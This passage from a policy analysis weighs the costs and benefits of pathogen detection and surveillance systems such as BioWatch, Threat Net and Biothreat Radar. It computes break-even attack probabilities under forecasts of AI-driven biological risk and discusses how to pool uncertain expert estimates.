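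Waiting for a second day of data also delays the response by a day, which is a third of the time available for giving antibiotics after an anthrax release, so officials should take cheap precautions while they wait. A second test of the same material may only reproduce the first error, as with BioWatch's repeat tests, so it is better to send a fresh sample to a different laboratory.

Publishing error rates helps people judge how seriously to take an alarm. A program that monitored deaths in English hospitals had a 0.1% chance per year of a false alert for each diagnosis or procedure group at each hospital trust. With 135 trusts and 122 groups, chance could cause up to 17 alerts a year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* calculates that chance could account for 49 of the 255 alerts over three years, or 19%. An official who knew only the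 0.1% rate might have thought nearly every alert was real. Operators should therefore publish the expected number of false alarms a year as well as the rate per test, and update both whenever they add data or change the model.

Limiting how many alerts each analyst reviews addresses fatigue more directly. Coletta and Zhou ranked the national system's alerts by features such as the number of patients and how often the alert had recurred, then reviewed the top 20. They found real clusters, including one of healthcare workers exposed to a bacterium that causes meningitis. Delphi likewise replaced its alerts with a list of data points, which an AI method ranks by how far each departs from expectations. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the rest no longer seems worth checking. In a three-month trial, they recorded events 54 times as fast as they had when searching by hand.

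That result comes from a handful of reviewers and the team that built the system, and many of the events were errors in the data. It also measures how quickly reviewers found events, not how many outbreaks they missed. Limiting how many alerts staff read leaves the lower-ranked ones unread, and the first traces of an attack may be faint enough to be among them. An operator could estimate how much the limit misses by having staff review a random sample of the unread alerts. Real attacks are so rare that the operator would also need to add simulated ones to the data.

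Leaving expensive decisions to people is the most valuable of these safeguards if it prevents even a few mistaken mass responses. Suppose an always-on-call panel of experts adds $10 million a year to the cost of the example system and reduces mistaken responses from one every 50 years to one every 200. The break-even probability would fall from 2.1% to 1.45%. The panel would be worth its cost unless it delayed real responses enough to reduce *B* by more than 31%.

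This works only if the experts see the underlying evidence. If they receive only a model's conclusion and a persuasive summary, they may just approve it. The MetaBridge paper proposes a standard report that explains where a sample came from, how the laboratory tested it, what the method's limitations are and which actions would be proportionate. It also calls for rules, set before an alarm, about who has the authority to act and how quickly. Health departments could test the report and the rules in exercises that simulate both attacks and false alarms. If every alarm in an exercise signaled an attack, officials would learn to respond quickly but not to recognize an error.

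## The probability at which sensors, surveillance and response pay for themselves

The example system breaks even when the probability of an attack is 1.1% a year, and the forecasters' medians fall on both sides of that figure. The table gives the system's net value at five of these medians. For each one, the last two columns show the running cost or the loss averted per attack caught that would bring the net value to zero.

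| Probability of attack per year | Forecast | Net value per year | Running cost that breaks even | Loss averted that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Parry and colleagues, after the Active Site trial | −$90 million | $10 million | $275 billion |
| 0.3% | Williams and colleagues, baseline | −$80 million | $20 million | $183 billion |
| 0.7% | Parry and colleagues, if 25% of novices succeed with AI | −$40 million | $60 million | $79 billion |
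| 1.3% | Parry and colleagues, if 50% of novices succeed with AI | +$20 million | $120 million | $42 billion |
| 1.5% | Williams and colleagues, if AI matches top virologists | +$40 million | $140 million | $37 billion |

At a probability of 0.3%, the system would pay for itself if it cost $20 million a year to run instead of $100 million. It would also pay for itself at full price if each early warning averted 18% of the $1 trillion loss ($183 billion) instead of 5%. That would be difficult for a city's health department to achieve, but DHS planners assumed a much larger share for anthrax. A faster response could therefore justify the same sensors even if the threat did not increase.

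Safeguards that lower the probability of attack also lower the value of detection, so a government that trusts its safeguards should buy less detection. Experts expected strong safeguards to cut the probability from 1.25% to 0.4%. That drop would reduce the example system's value by $85 million a year, but it would also reduce the expected loss from attacks by $8.5 billion a year, a hundred times as much.

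### What two days of warning are worth

*The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) estimates how the cost of an attack depends on the speed of the response. In its model, developed at the CDC, an attack exposes 100,000 people in the suburbs of a large city to one of three airborne bacteria. Without preventive treatment, anthrax would kill 32,875 of them and cost $26.2 billion. Tularemia would kill 6,188, and brucellosis, which causes long illness but is seldom fatal, would kill 413.

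Kaufmann and colleagues then used insurance pricing to estimate how much a government could justify spending on preparedness. An *actuarially fair premium* equals the expected loss that a policy covers. For a government, they defined the equivalent as the reduction in the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss that treatment could avoid. Their example assumed a 1% yearly chance of an anthrax attack. Measures that cut this to 0.1% and allowed treatment to start six days after a release would justify spending $3.2 million to $9.1 million a year. Measures that nearly eliminated the risk and allowed treatment on the day of the release would justify up to $223.5 million a year.

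This formula undervalues prevention. Preventing an attack avoids its full cost of $26.2 billion, so cutting the probability from 1% to 0.1% saves 0.9% of that, or about $236 million a year, however slow the response would have been. Kaufmann and colleagues multiplied the 0.9% by only the avoidable loss, which is small when treatment starts late. The formula is therefore part of the reason they concluded that response speed affects the premium more than prevention does.

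Their estimates of the cost of each day of delay do not have this problem and are more useful for valuing a sensor. Treatment could avoid up to $22.4 billion of the anthrax loss if it started on the day of the release, $15.9 billion on day two, $8.4 billion on day three and only $1.0 billion on day six. A sensor's *B* is the difference between the avoidable loss with a warning and without one. The next table applies this to a warning that brings treatment forward by two days, using the example system's costs and its 20% share caught.

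| Treatment starts without a warning | Treatment starts with a warning | Loss averted by the warning | Break-even probability | Break-even with each death valued at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 6 | Day 4 | $3.2 billion | 17% | 1.4% |
| Day 5 | Day 3 | $6.4 billion | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Day 4 | Day 2 | $11.7 billion | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Day 3 | Day 1 | $11.7 billion | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Day 2 | Day 0 | $6.5 billion | 8.5% | 0.7% |

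The two break-even columns differ so much because Kaufmann and colleagues valued a death at about $790,000, the average person's future earnings discounted at 3% a year. Nearly all the loss from anthrax comes from deaths, so valuing each death at $10 million instead makes a warning about 13 times as valuable. The value a government places on a life can therefore affect the result more than whether the probability of attack is 0.3% or 1.5%.

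A two-day warning is most valuable when the response is neither very slow nor very fast. In the model, 80% of the victims have symptoms by the end of day four, so a warning that only brings treatment forward to that day comes too late for most of them. If treatment would start on day two even without a warning, few people would be ill by then, so a warning would save fewer additional people.

These figures are for an anthrax attack on a suburb, so they cannot be compared directly with most published forecasts, which concern epidemics. Kaufmann and colleagues assumed that the weather would be ideal for the attacker and that 90% of exposed people would take part in treatment. They had to estimate how well the drugs would work from limited clinical and experimental data. They left out disruption to commerce, which would add to the economic losses from an attack.

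The model also includes the cost of treating people who were never exposed. Up to 15 of them might seek treatment for each exposed person, because nobody would know exactly where the cloud had gone. Treating about 1.5 million people with the most expensive combination would cost roughly $355 million, or 2% of the loss that treatment starting on day two could avoid. If drugs and clinic visits were the only costs, officials should start treatment once the probability of an attack passed about 2%. The threshold in the example is higher, at 10%, because the example assumes a $5 billion response, and most of that cost would have to come from closures and other disruption.

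Mass treatment is harder to justify after a small attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues reduced the number of people exposed to 10,000, treatment that began on day four or later cost more than it saved. Most of the money would go to treating people who had not been exposed.

### Response capacity as an investment

Kaufmann and colleagues recommended spending most of a preparedness budget on rapid response, including laboratories, drug stockpiles and local plans. Their figures for anthrax support this. If treatment would normally start on day four, distributing drugs a day faster would avert another $4.2 billion in losses in every attack. A sensor that gave two days' warning would avert $11.7 billion, but only in the attacks it detected. If it detected one in five, it would avert an average of $2.3 billion per attack.

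Better response and better detection can also make each other more valuable. Suppose that spending $100 million a year on staff, exercises and drug-distribution sites would double the example system's *B* to $100 billion. Suppose this spending would also avert $10 billion in losses in every attack, whether or not a sensor detected it, because drugs would reach people sooner after doctors diagnosed the first patients.

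| | Cost per year | Average loss averted per attack | Break-even probability | Net value per year, *p* = 0.3% | Net value per year, *p* = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | $110 million | $10 billion | 1.1% | −$80 million | +$40 million |
| Better response only | $100 million | $10 billion | 1.0% | −$70 million | +$50 million |
| Both | $210 million | $30 billion | 0.7% | −$120 million | +$240 million |

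Sensors and a better response together break even at a lower probability of attack than either does alone. If the government has already paid for the better response, the sensors' break-even probability halves to 0.55%. But if the probability of attack is 0.3%, buying both loses more money than buying either one, even though the two investments complement each other.

Faster diagnosis in hospitals would make sensors less valuable, and it might be a better investment because it helps wherever the attack takes place. A planner choosing between sensors should therefore first estimate how quickly the city would recognize an attack and distribute drugs if it had no sensors.

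In *Biologic terrorism*, a commentary on the anthrax model, Russell (1997) pointed out that the level of preparedness the model assumes would take a major national effort. Current budget figures suggest the scale. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, the agencies' plan would raise yearly funding for the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds emergency drugs and vaccines, from $750 million to $2.1 billion in 2027. Funding for BARDA, which pays companies to develop such products, would rise from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion.

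The president's 2027 budget request instead recommends cuts to health care readiness and to programs for emergency drugs and vaccines, according to ASPR, the federal preparedness agency that runs the stockpile. If Congress adopted those cuts and funded new sensors, it would be paying for warnings that the country was less able to act on.

Protection against attacks alone would rarely justify spending on the scale of the agencies' plan. If the yearly probability of an attack were 0.3%, the extra $1.35 billion a year for the stockpile would have to avert $450 billion in losses per attack to break even, nearly half of the loss in the example. If the stockpile were equally useful in natural pandemics, and the yearly probability of one were 2%, the spending would have to avert only about $59 billion per event.

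### The value of catching natural disease

Suppose the example system could also detect natural pandemics, that one begins in 2% of years, and that the share caught (20%) and the losses ($50 billion) are the same as for attacks. Catching natural pandemics would then be worth 0.02 × 0.2 × $50 billion = $200 million a year.

| Probability of attack per year | Net value per year, attacks only | Net value per year, attacks and natural pandemics |
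|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$110 million | +$90 million |
| 0.3% | −$80 million | +$120 million |
| 1.5% | +$40 million | +$240 million |

With natural pandemics included, the system pays for itself even if nobody ever attacks. An AI-driven rise in *p* from 0.3% to 1.5% adds $120 million a year to the system's value in both columns, but it changes the decision only for a system that detects only attacks. Estimates of how much AI helps attackers therefore matter most for programs such as BioWatch, because an anthrax cloud over a city has no natural equivalent.

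AI could still affect how large a general-purpose network should be. Suppose that raising the share caught from 0.2 to 0.3 would cost another $150 million a year, and that the chance of a natural pandemic is 2%. The improvement would be worth $115 million if the probability of attack were 0.3%, which is too little to justify the cost, and $175 million if it were 1.5%, which is enough.

The assumed 2% yearly chance of a natural pandemic is consistent with history. Two pandemics in a little over a hundred years, the 1918 influenza and Covid-19, each killed more than half a million Americans. The assumption that the system catches natural pandemics as often as attacks is weaker, because a natural pandemic may begin in a country with no sensors. But with no attacks at all, the system would need to catch only 11% of natural pandemics, rather than the assumed 20%, to break even.

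Smaller outbreaks add to the value of surveillance every year. The United States had nearly 2,300 measles cases in 2025 and nearly 1,800 more by mid-May 2026. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) said that wastewater monitoring often makes it possible to stop an outbreak early.

A hepatitis C investigation suggests how much stopping an outbreak can save. In 2025, the CDC helped Florida investigate infections at a pain clinic. In its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, the CDC estimated that its work had prevented 56 further infections and would save $9.4 million over five years. If the example system led to six successes of that size a year, the savings would offset about half of its costs and lower its break-even probability from 1.1% to 0.54%. Only outbreaks that doctors and health departments would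 otherwise have found later or missed should count.

Many specialists argue for combined systems on these grounds. The review *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* calls it inefficient to split preparedness by cause, because the organisms that attackers might use mostly cause natural outbreaks first. The Center for Health Security (2026) also wants a single national genomic surveillance system to warn of local outbreaks, pandemics and engineered threats. The review also warns about cost, noting that vaccination against the 2009 influenza pandemic was economically worthwhile in the United States but that a similar policy in Australia wasted a great deal of vaccine.

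The natural outbreaks that a combined system finds still count as false alarms when the aim is to detect attacks. This matters less if the first steps of the response are the same for natural outbreaks and attacks.

### Threat Net and RAND's comparison

Hospitals are an obvious place to look for both natural and deliberate epidemics. In *Threat Net*, Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023) proposed sequencing samples from patients with symptoms in emergency departments that serve 30% of the US population. They estimated that the network would cost $400 million to $800 million a year. They also estimated a 95% chance that it would detect a new respiratory virus similar to SARS-CoV-2 by the time ten patients had come to emergency departments and 79 people in the country had been infected.

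Covering 30% of the population could be enough. If each of the ten patients independently had a 30% chance of choosing a covered hospital, there would be a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) that at least one would do so. Tests that missed some infections would reduce this a little. But the first patients in a real outbreak may all live in one city, and if that city's hospitals were not in the network, the network could miss all ten.

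The break-even probability for Threat Net depends on how much harm an early warning would prevent. Covid-19 did an estimated $14 trillion of economic damage in the United States by the end of 2023, according to the insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2025). If detection averted 1% of such a loss, *B* would be $140 billion. At a 95% detection rate, Threat Net would then break even at a yearly probability of 0.3% to 0.6%, before counting false alarms. That is below the assumed 2% chance of a natural pandemic. However, a warning might avert much less than 1% of the loss if the disease had begun abroad and other countries had already identified it.

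Surveillance can also happen outside hospitals. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, a RAND study by Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), compares three ways of deciding when to sequence samples. In the syndromic strategy, patients' symptoms trigger sequencing. In the wearable strategy, changes in body measurements from wearable devices trigger it. The environmental strategy samples continuously and increases sampling when outside reports suggest an outbreak.

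In the main scenario, which used the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, environmental sampling improved detection most, followed by wearables. Both lost some of their advantage over watching for symptoms when the disease spread faster, when more infected people had symptoms, or when people became infectious sooner after catching it, because sick people reveal the outbreak quickly in those cases.

The RAND model represents a deployed military force, so its ranking may not hold for a city. Commanders can issue wearable devices to everyone and know whose waste goes into which tank, while a city has to rely on volunteers and shared sewers. The model compares cost with speed of detection, but calculating a break-even probability also requires an estimate of the harm that faster detection would prevent. Demarsh and colleagues recommended a limited deployment to measure real costs and performance. *Strategic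 Investment in Surveillance for Pandemic Preparedness*, by Fan, Smitham and colleagues, also called for independent evaluation, because such investments are hard to judge before a pandemic tests them.

### Biothreat Radar

The US government's main proposal for pathogen-agnostic detection is Biothreat Radar, a CDC initiative intended for natural, accidental and deliberate threats. The administration first requested money for it in the 2026 budget, asking for $49.4 million, according to NACCHO, an association of local health departments. The agency's operating plan for that year shows much smaller increases for the two budget lines that now include the initiative, with an extra $3 million for CDC's genomics program, Advanced Molecular Detection, and $4 million for quarantine work.

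Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised the system in a newspaper article as an example of what the agency could do. People inside and outside the CDC said the system did not appear to exist yet, according to NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn't Appear to Exist*. Some biosecurity experts were also uneasy about how it might use AI.

The 2027 request would add $45 million. Of this, $22 million would go to travel and port health, mainly to expand a program that tests arriving air travelers who volunteer, and the rest would go to Advanced Molecular Detection. More than a million travelers had taken part in the program by January 2026, and in June 2025 it found the first known case of a new branch of H3N2 influenza.

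The House Appropriations Committee announced that its 2027 bill supports the request to fully fund Biothreat Radar. The Senate committee released its own bill in November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), so the final amount depends on an agreement between the two chambers.

Grimm proposed a larger version, with $80 million a year for collecting and sequencing samples:

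- $44 million would pay for nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports. By Grimm's estimate, these would reveal a new respiratory infection before 0.015% of air travelers had caught it.
- $10 million would pay for testing aircraft wastewater at six airports, which would reveal a partly different set of infections before 0.04% of travelers had caught them.
- $26 million would pay for sequencing samples from patients with respiratory symptoms whose tests for known infections were negative.

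If travelers were as likely to be infected as other residents of their home city, an infection rate of 0.015% among them would mean 1,500 infected people in a city of 10 million. The wastewater program would cost less than a quarter as much, but it would detect an infection only at a level about 2.7 times as high, or roughly six days later if infections doubled every four days. Neither program would be much help at first if someone released a virus inside the United States, because both monitor arriving travelers. The patient samples would be more useful in that case.

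No one has published enough data to calculate a break-even probability for Biothreat Radar. The next table instead uses the formula to show how much loss the program would have to avert per event to break even. It divides each proposal's yearly cost by the probability of an event, leaving out false alarms. The result, *s × B*, is an average over all events, including those the program misses.

| Proposal | Cost per year | Attacks only, 0.3% | Attacks only, 1.5% | Attacks and natural pandemics, 2.3% |
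|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat Radar, 2027 increase | $45 million | $15 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Grimm's proposal, including data analysis | $100 million | $33 billion | $7 billion | $4 billion |
| Threat Net | $400–800 million | $133–267 billion | $27–53 billion | $17–35 billion |

$2 billion is about one seven-thousandth of the loss from an event as costly as Covid-19. The program could avert that much by catching one such pandemic in ten and preventing 0.14% of its damage. A modest version could therefore be justified even if AI has not raised the probability of an attack. Threat Net has to avert much more, but still only 0.1% to 0.25% of the Covid-19 loss if natural pandemics count.

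### How much time early detection gains

Even these small percentages apply only if detection leaves time to respond, and it may not. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, a modeling study, estimated that monitoring hospital patients in Wuhan would have revealed Covid-19 after about 2,300 infections instead of 3,400, a gain of only about three days. It also estimated that monitoring sewage from an area of 650,000 people would have found the virus later than doctors did. RAND also found that special detection systems lost part of their advantage when a disease spread quickly.

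The gain is much larger for some other diseases. The same study estimated that hospital monitoring could have revealed HIV 110 weeks earlier, because infected people can go years without serious symptoms.

The design of the system matters too. Threat Net would detect a similar virus after 79 infections, compared with 2,300 in the Wuhan model. The difference is almost five doublings, or nearly three weeks if infections double every four days. The two models cover different countries, and results like these depend heavily on which patients the hospitals test, how many positive tests trigger an alarm, and how long the results take. In the Wuhan model, sewage monitoring would also have detected the outbreak before doctors did if each treatment plant had served fewer than 480,000 people.

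A few days' extra warning can also be worth a lot. *The value of environmental surveillance for pandemic response* models a pandemic like Covid-19 in which environmental monitoring runs five days ahead of symptom-based surveillance. Over the first year, deaths fall from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people, and the net benefit is $1,450 per person, with a range of $609 to $2,740. For a country of 340 million, that is about $490 billion. If the example system gave this warning in one pandemic out of five, it would break even at a yearly probability of about 0.11%, or 0.27% if the benefit were at the low end of the range.

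That model estimates the value of a signal that helps officials time their measures throughout the first year, rather than the value of discovering the disease. The benefit also depends on how well the public health measures work, and the signal's lead time is uncertain. *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada* (Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues, 2026) considered lead times of one to ten days.

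When an outbreak spreads faster, earlier detection gains fewer days, but each day is more valuable. Suppose that one system detects an outbreak at 100 infections and another at 1,600, four doublings later. The first system gains 16 days if infections double every four days, but only eight if they double every two days. In both cases, the response begins when the outbreak is one sixteenth the size. That helps health workers trace and isolate the first patients, provided that they can move twice as fast in the faster outbreak. It helps less with work that takes a fixed number of months, such as making a vaccine, although an earlier start should still bring the first doses forward by about the time gained.

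The Wuhan study's other caution is harder to answer. Sewage usually cannot show whether a disease is severe or mild, whereas a positive test in a hospital patient shows that the infection can make people seriously ill. Officials who learn of a new virus from sewage may therefore wait for hospital cases before taking costly measures, and lose the days they gained by detecting it early.

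## What uncertainty about the probability changes

AI may raise the probability of an attack, *p*, and also makes it harder to estimate. A given detection system is more valuable when *p* is higher, but greater uncertainty about *p* may not change the system's value.

The net value of a fixed system rises in a straight line with *p*. For the example system, *V* = $10 billion × *p* − $110 million. Suppose one planner is sure that *p* is 1%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The system would have an expected loss of $60 million at 0.5% and an expected gain of $40 million at 1.5%. These average to a $10 million loss, the same as the confident planner expects. A government that counts only expected value and has to make one final decision now therefore needs only the mean of *p*.

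This shortcut fails if the other terms vary with *p*. Righetti also considered a scenario in which AI helps attackers find viruses that would spread. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the estimated deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. Suppose the example system's *B* is $50 billion if *p* is 0.1% and $100 billion if *p* is 3%, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected benefit is $305 million a year, but using the averages of *p* and *B* gives only $233 million. The shortcut would instead overstate the benefit if the added attacks were harder to treat, or if attackers adapted to the sensors.

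### Mean and median

Most of the forecasts in earlier sections are medians, but the formula needs a mean. The two differ when beliefs are skewed, as they usually are for rare events, because *p* cannot fall below zero but could be many times higher than the central estimate. Analysts often represent such beliefs with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve. Its mean is:

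**mean = median × e^(σ² / 2)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of *p*, a measure of how uncertain the planner is. If the median is 0.3% and σ is 1.5, the planner is 90% sure that *p* lies between 0.025% and 3.5%. The mean is 0.92%, about three times the median. Using the median would understate the expected benefit by a factor of three and put the example system's expected net loss at $80 million a year instead of $18 million. Nearly half of the mean comes from a 6% chance that *p* is above 3%.

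More uncertainty can therefore make a system worth buying even if the median stays the same. With a median of 0.3%, the mean passes the example system's break-even point once σ exceeds about 1.6. This happens only because the high values move further from the median than the low ones do, which raises the mean. If new evidence widened the range but left the mean unchanged, the system's expected value would not change.

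The same adjustment changes Righetti's results substantially. Lognormal distributions fitted to the published 90% ranges have means of about 0.35% at baseline and 2.6% with AI, compared with medians of 0.15% and 1.05%. With these means, the example system would still lose about $75 million a year at baseline, but in the AI scenario it would gain about $150 million a year instead of losing $5 million.

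However, the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where the evidence is weakest. The upper end of Righetti's range for the AI scenario is about 13% a year, or one epidemic from a lone attacker every eight years. A planner who counted every value above 5% as 5% would get a mean of 1.7%. The system would still pay for itself, but the gain would be less than half as large.

### Combining forecasters who disagree

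A planner with many forecasts has to combine them into one number. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median was 0.3%, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. Those figures imply a mean of at least 0.33% but no useful upper limit. The mean would reach 1.1% if the top quarter averaged between 3.1% and 4.1%, depending on the other answers. A single answer of 50% would add 0.65 percentage points to the mean of 77 forecasts.

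The next table compares four rules for pooling the estimates of an invented panel of five. Four members answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and the fifth answers either 2% or 10%. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

| Pooling rule | Highest answer is 2% | Example system's net value | Highest answer is 10% | Example system's net value |
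|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68% | −$42 million | 2.28% | +$118 million |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 0.47% | −$63 million | 0.47% | −$63 million |
| Median | 0.30% | −$80 million | 0.30% | −$80 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.20% | −$90 million | 0.28% | −$82 million |

Only the mean makes the system look worthwhile, and only because of one person's answer. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean when one expert is right and nobody knows which. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the essay recommends 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. It also points out that expected value depends on probabilities, not their logarithms, so a credible high answer should matter more than the difference between two tiny ones.

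One reader of the essay replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader noted that medians and averages of log odds have been more accurate than means on Metaculus, a forecasting site. That is useful evidence about forecasters in general, but most Metaculus questions concern events much more common than a biological attack.

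The best way to combine forecasts also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. If two experts saw the same flip, the combined answer is still two thirds. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, it is three quarters, which is higher than either expert's answer.

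*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that simple averages are typically not extreme enough for yes-or-no events. To know which way to push the average, an analyst needs a starting probability that all the experts accept, and there is none for biological attacks. The forecasters also rely on much the same history and the same few experiments, so pushing their average in either direction would be hard to justify.

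Weighting people by accuracy would lower the estimate. Parry and colleagues report that the 15 people who best predicted the Active Site trial gave a median of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterward. But predicting how many novices will complete a laboratory task is a different skill from estimating the chance of a mass killing. The full group's answers also moved closer together in the second round, after people had seen each other's forecasts. Some of that agreement may be conformity, so the narrower range may overstate how much people learned.

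A sensible planner would calculate the net value of detection under several rules for pooling probability estimates. If the rules give different results, the reasons behind the highest estimates deserve the most scrutiny, because those estimates determine the outcome.

### What better information is worth

Uncertainty also matters when a government can learn more before deciding whether to build. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. The example system loses $100 million a year at 0.1% and gains $190 million at 3%, so building it now is worth $45 million a year on average. If the government knew *p* first, it would build only at 3%, and the average would be $95 million. The information is therefore worth up to $50 million a year, because it gives a 50% chance of avoiding a $100 million annual loss.

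Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth $21 million a year, but one that was right less than about 66% of the time would be worth nothing, because the government should build the system whatever the study found.

Information about *p* is also worthless when every plausible value of *p* leads to the same decision. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* found that stockpiling an antiviral drug would save the economy money if pandemics came more often than once every 80 years, or 1.25% a year. It counted at least 31 pandemics in the previous 400 years, or nearly 8% a year. A more precise estimate would probably not change the decision to stockpile.

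A new laboratory trial could change the decision about the example system, but only if the result were dramatic. The forecasters' median would rise above break-even, to 1.3%, if half of novices succeeded with AI, but not if only a quarter did. If a planner would otherwise not build the system, a 5% chance of the first result makes the trial worth about $1 million a year to this one decision. Half of the forecasters expected a success rate between 6% and 7.5% in 2026, so they would presumably consider even a 5% chance of that result too high. They may be too confident, though, because the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI matched top virologists on a written test years before most of its participants expected. The trial would also inform decisions about safeguards, where far more money may be at stake.

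Waiting to see whether anyone attacks is a very slow way to estimate *p*. If *p* started out equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, 23 years without an attack would lower the probability of the 3% case from 50% to 34%, and the mean from 1.55% to 1.08%, just below break-even. This calculation assumes that *p* stayed constant. If AI has recently changed *p*, the attack-free years before capable AI are weak evidence about its current value.

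### Pilots and systems that can grow

A pilot would reveal little about *p*, but it is a good way to learn about the other terms. The limited deployment that Demarsh and colleagues recommend would also let operators try combining sequencing data with other surveillance.

Suppose a planner knows that *p* is 1.55% but thinks the example system is equally likely to catch 5% or 35% of attacks. Building it is again worth $45 million a year on average. A pilot that revealed the true share would add about $36 million a year, because the government could abandon a system that caught only 5%. If the pilot cost $10 million and delayed construction by a year, the total cost would be $55 million, including the $45 million lost to the delay. The added $36 million a year would cover that in about a year and a half.

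Expandable capacity would shorten the delay in starting the full system if *p* turns out to be high. Suppose there is a 20% chance that *p* is 3% and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. The full system would lose an average of $42 million a year. A version one fifth the size would lose $8.4 million a year if costs and benefits shrank in proportion. If the government expects to learn *p* in two years, keeping the small version until then would cost about $17 million. If it let the full system start two years sooner in the 3% case, the expected gain would be 20% of $380 million, or $76 million. This exceeds the $17 million cost, so the small system would be a good investment even though its own expected net value is negative.

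Flexibility can matter as much for the response. *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach* (Gavish and Huppert, 2026) examines the common practice of storing enough antivirals for a quarter of the population. In the paper's model, which assumed unlimited drugs, antivirals kept hospital demand manageable in moderate pandemics. In a very severe one, demand for beds was five to nine times US surge capacity even if everyone with symptoms received treatment, so a larger stockpile would not have solved the problem. The paper suggests smaller targeted reserves combined with home care and temporary measures to slow the spread.

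### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better information is expensive if a system takes years to build. Suppose construction costs an additional $60 million spread evenly over three years, and the government will learn in two years whether *p* is 0.1% or 3%. If it waits and *p* turns out to be 3%, it loses two years of a system worth $190 million a year, or $380 million. If it starts now and *p* turns out to be 0.1%, it can cancel after wasting $40 million. Starting now is better if the chance that *p* is 3% is above about 10%.

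The result depends on the government canceling the system when *p* turns out to be low. Public programs acquire staff, contractors and supporters in Congress, and some continue for years after the case for them has weakened. If the government would finish and run the system whatever *p* is, learning *p* would have no value, and only its mean would matter again.

Delays can also be much longer than planned. BioWatch was running within a year of its announcement, but DHS has tried for well over a decade to replace its equipment and failed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts of AI progress are right. It also advises against waiting for experts to agree, since they may keep disagreeing until events show who was right.

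### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an observation that officials agree in advance will prompt a particular action. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes one from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised waiting.

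Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgment.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory.
- Evidence shows that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

Panjabi pairs these triggers with independent testing of models, tools for tracing AI-generated designs, and wider screening of DNA orders and laboratories. Several of these actions would already have to be in place for anyone to notice the triggers. The actions also leave open what a government should do about detection once a trigger occurs.

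For the example system, a government could use the success rate in a repeated laboratory trial as the trigger for building. On the line through the forecasters' medians, the system breaks even when a little over 40% of novices succeed. But if the system takes three years to build, a government that waits for 40% will have it three years too late. If success rates were doubling every 18 months, the government would have to start building at about 10%. An early trigger will sometimes start projects that turn out to be unnecessary, which is another reason to make them easy to cancel.

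*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether AI has crossed it, can block action. AI developers' published thresholds differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them. A trigger therefore works best if officials also agree on who will measure it and how. Planning rules can also hinder action. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and that horizon is too short for a system that takes three years to build.

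### Aversion to catastrophe and to unknown odds

A government may reasonably pay extra to avoid an enormous loss. If it gave every dollar lost in a catastrophe 1.5 times the usual weight, the example system's break-even probability would fall from 1.1% to 0.73%.

Ordinary risk aversion justifies a much smaller adjustment if the whole country shares the loss. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, a $1 trillion loss lowers average income by about 3%. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, a common assumption, a dollar saved in the catastrophe is worth about 7% more than usual. Break-even would fall only to 1.03%. A larger adjustment would need another justification, such as losses concentrated in one city or the danger of social collapse.

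The example system is also weak protection against catastrophe. When it works, it reduces the expected death toll from 100,000 to 95,000. Someone who especially fears the worst outcomes should prefer similarly priced measures that prevent attacks or sharply limit them.

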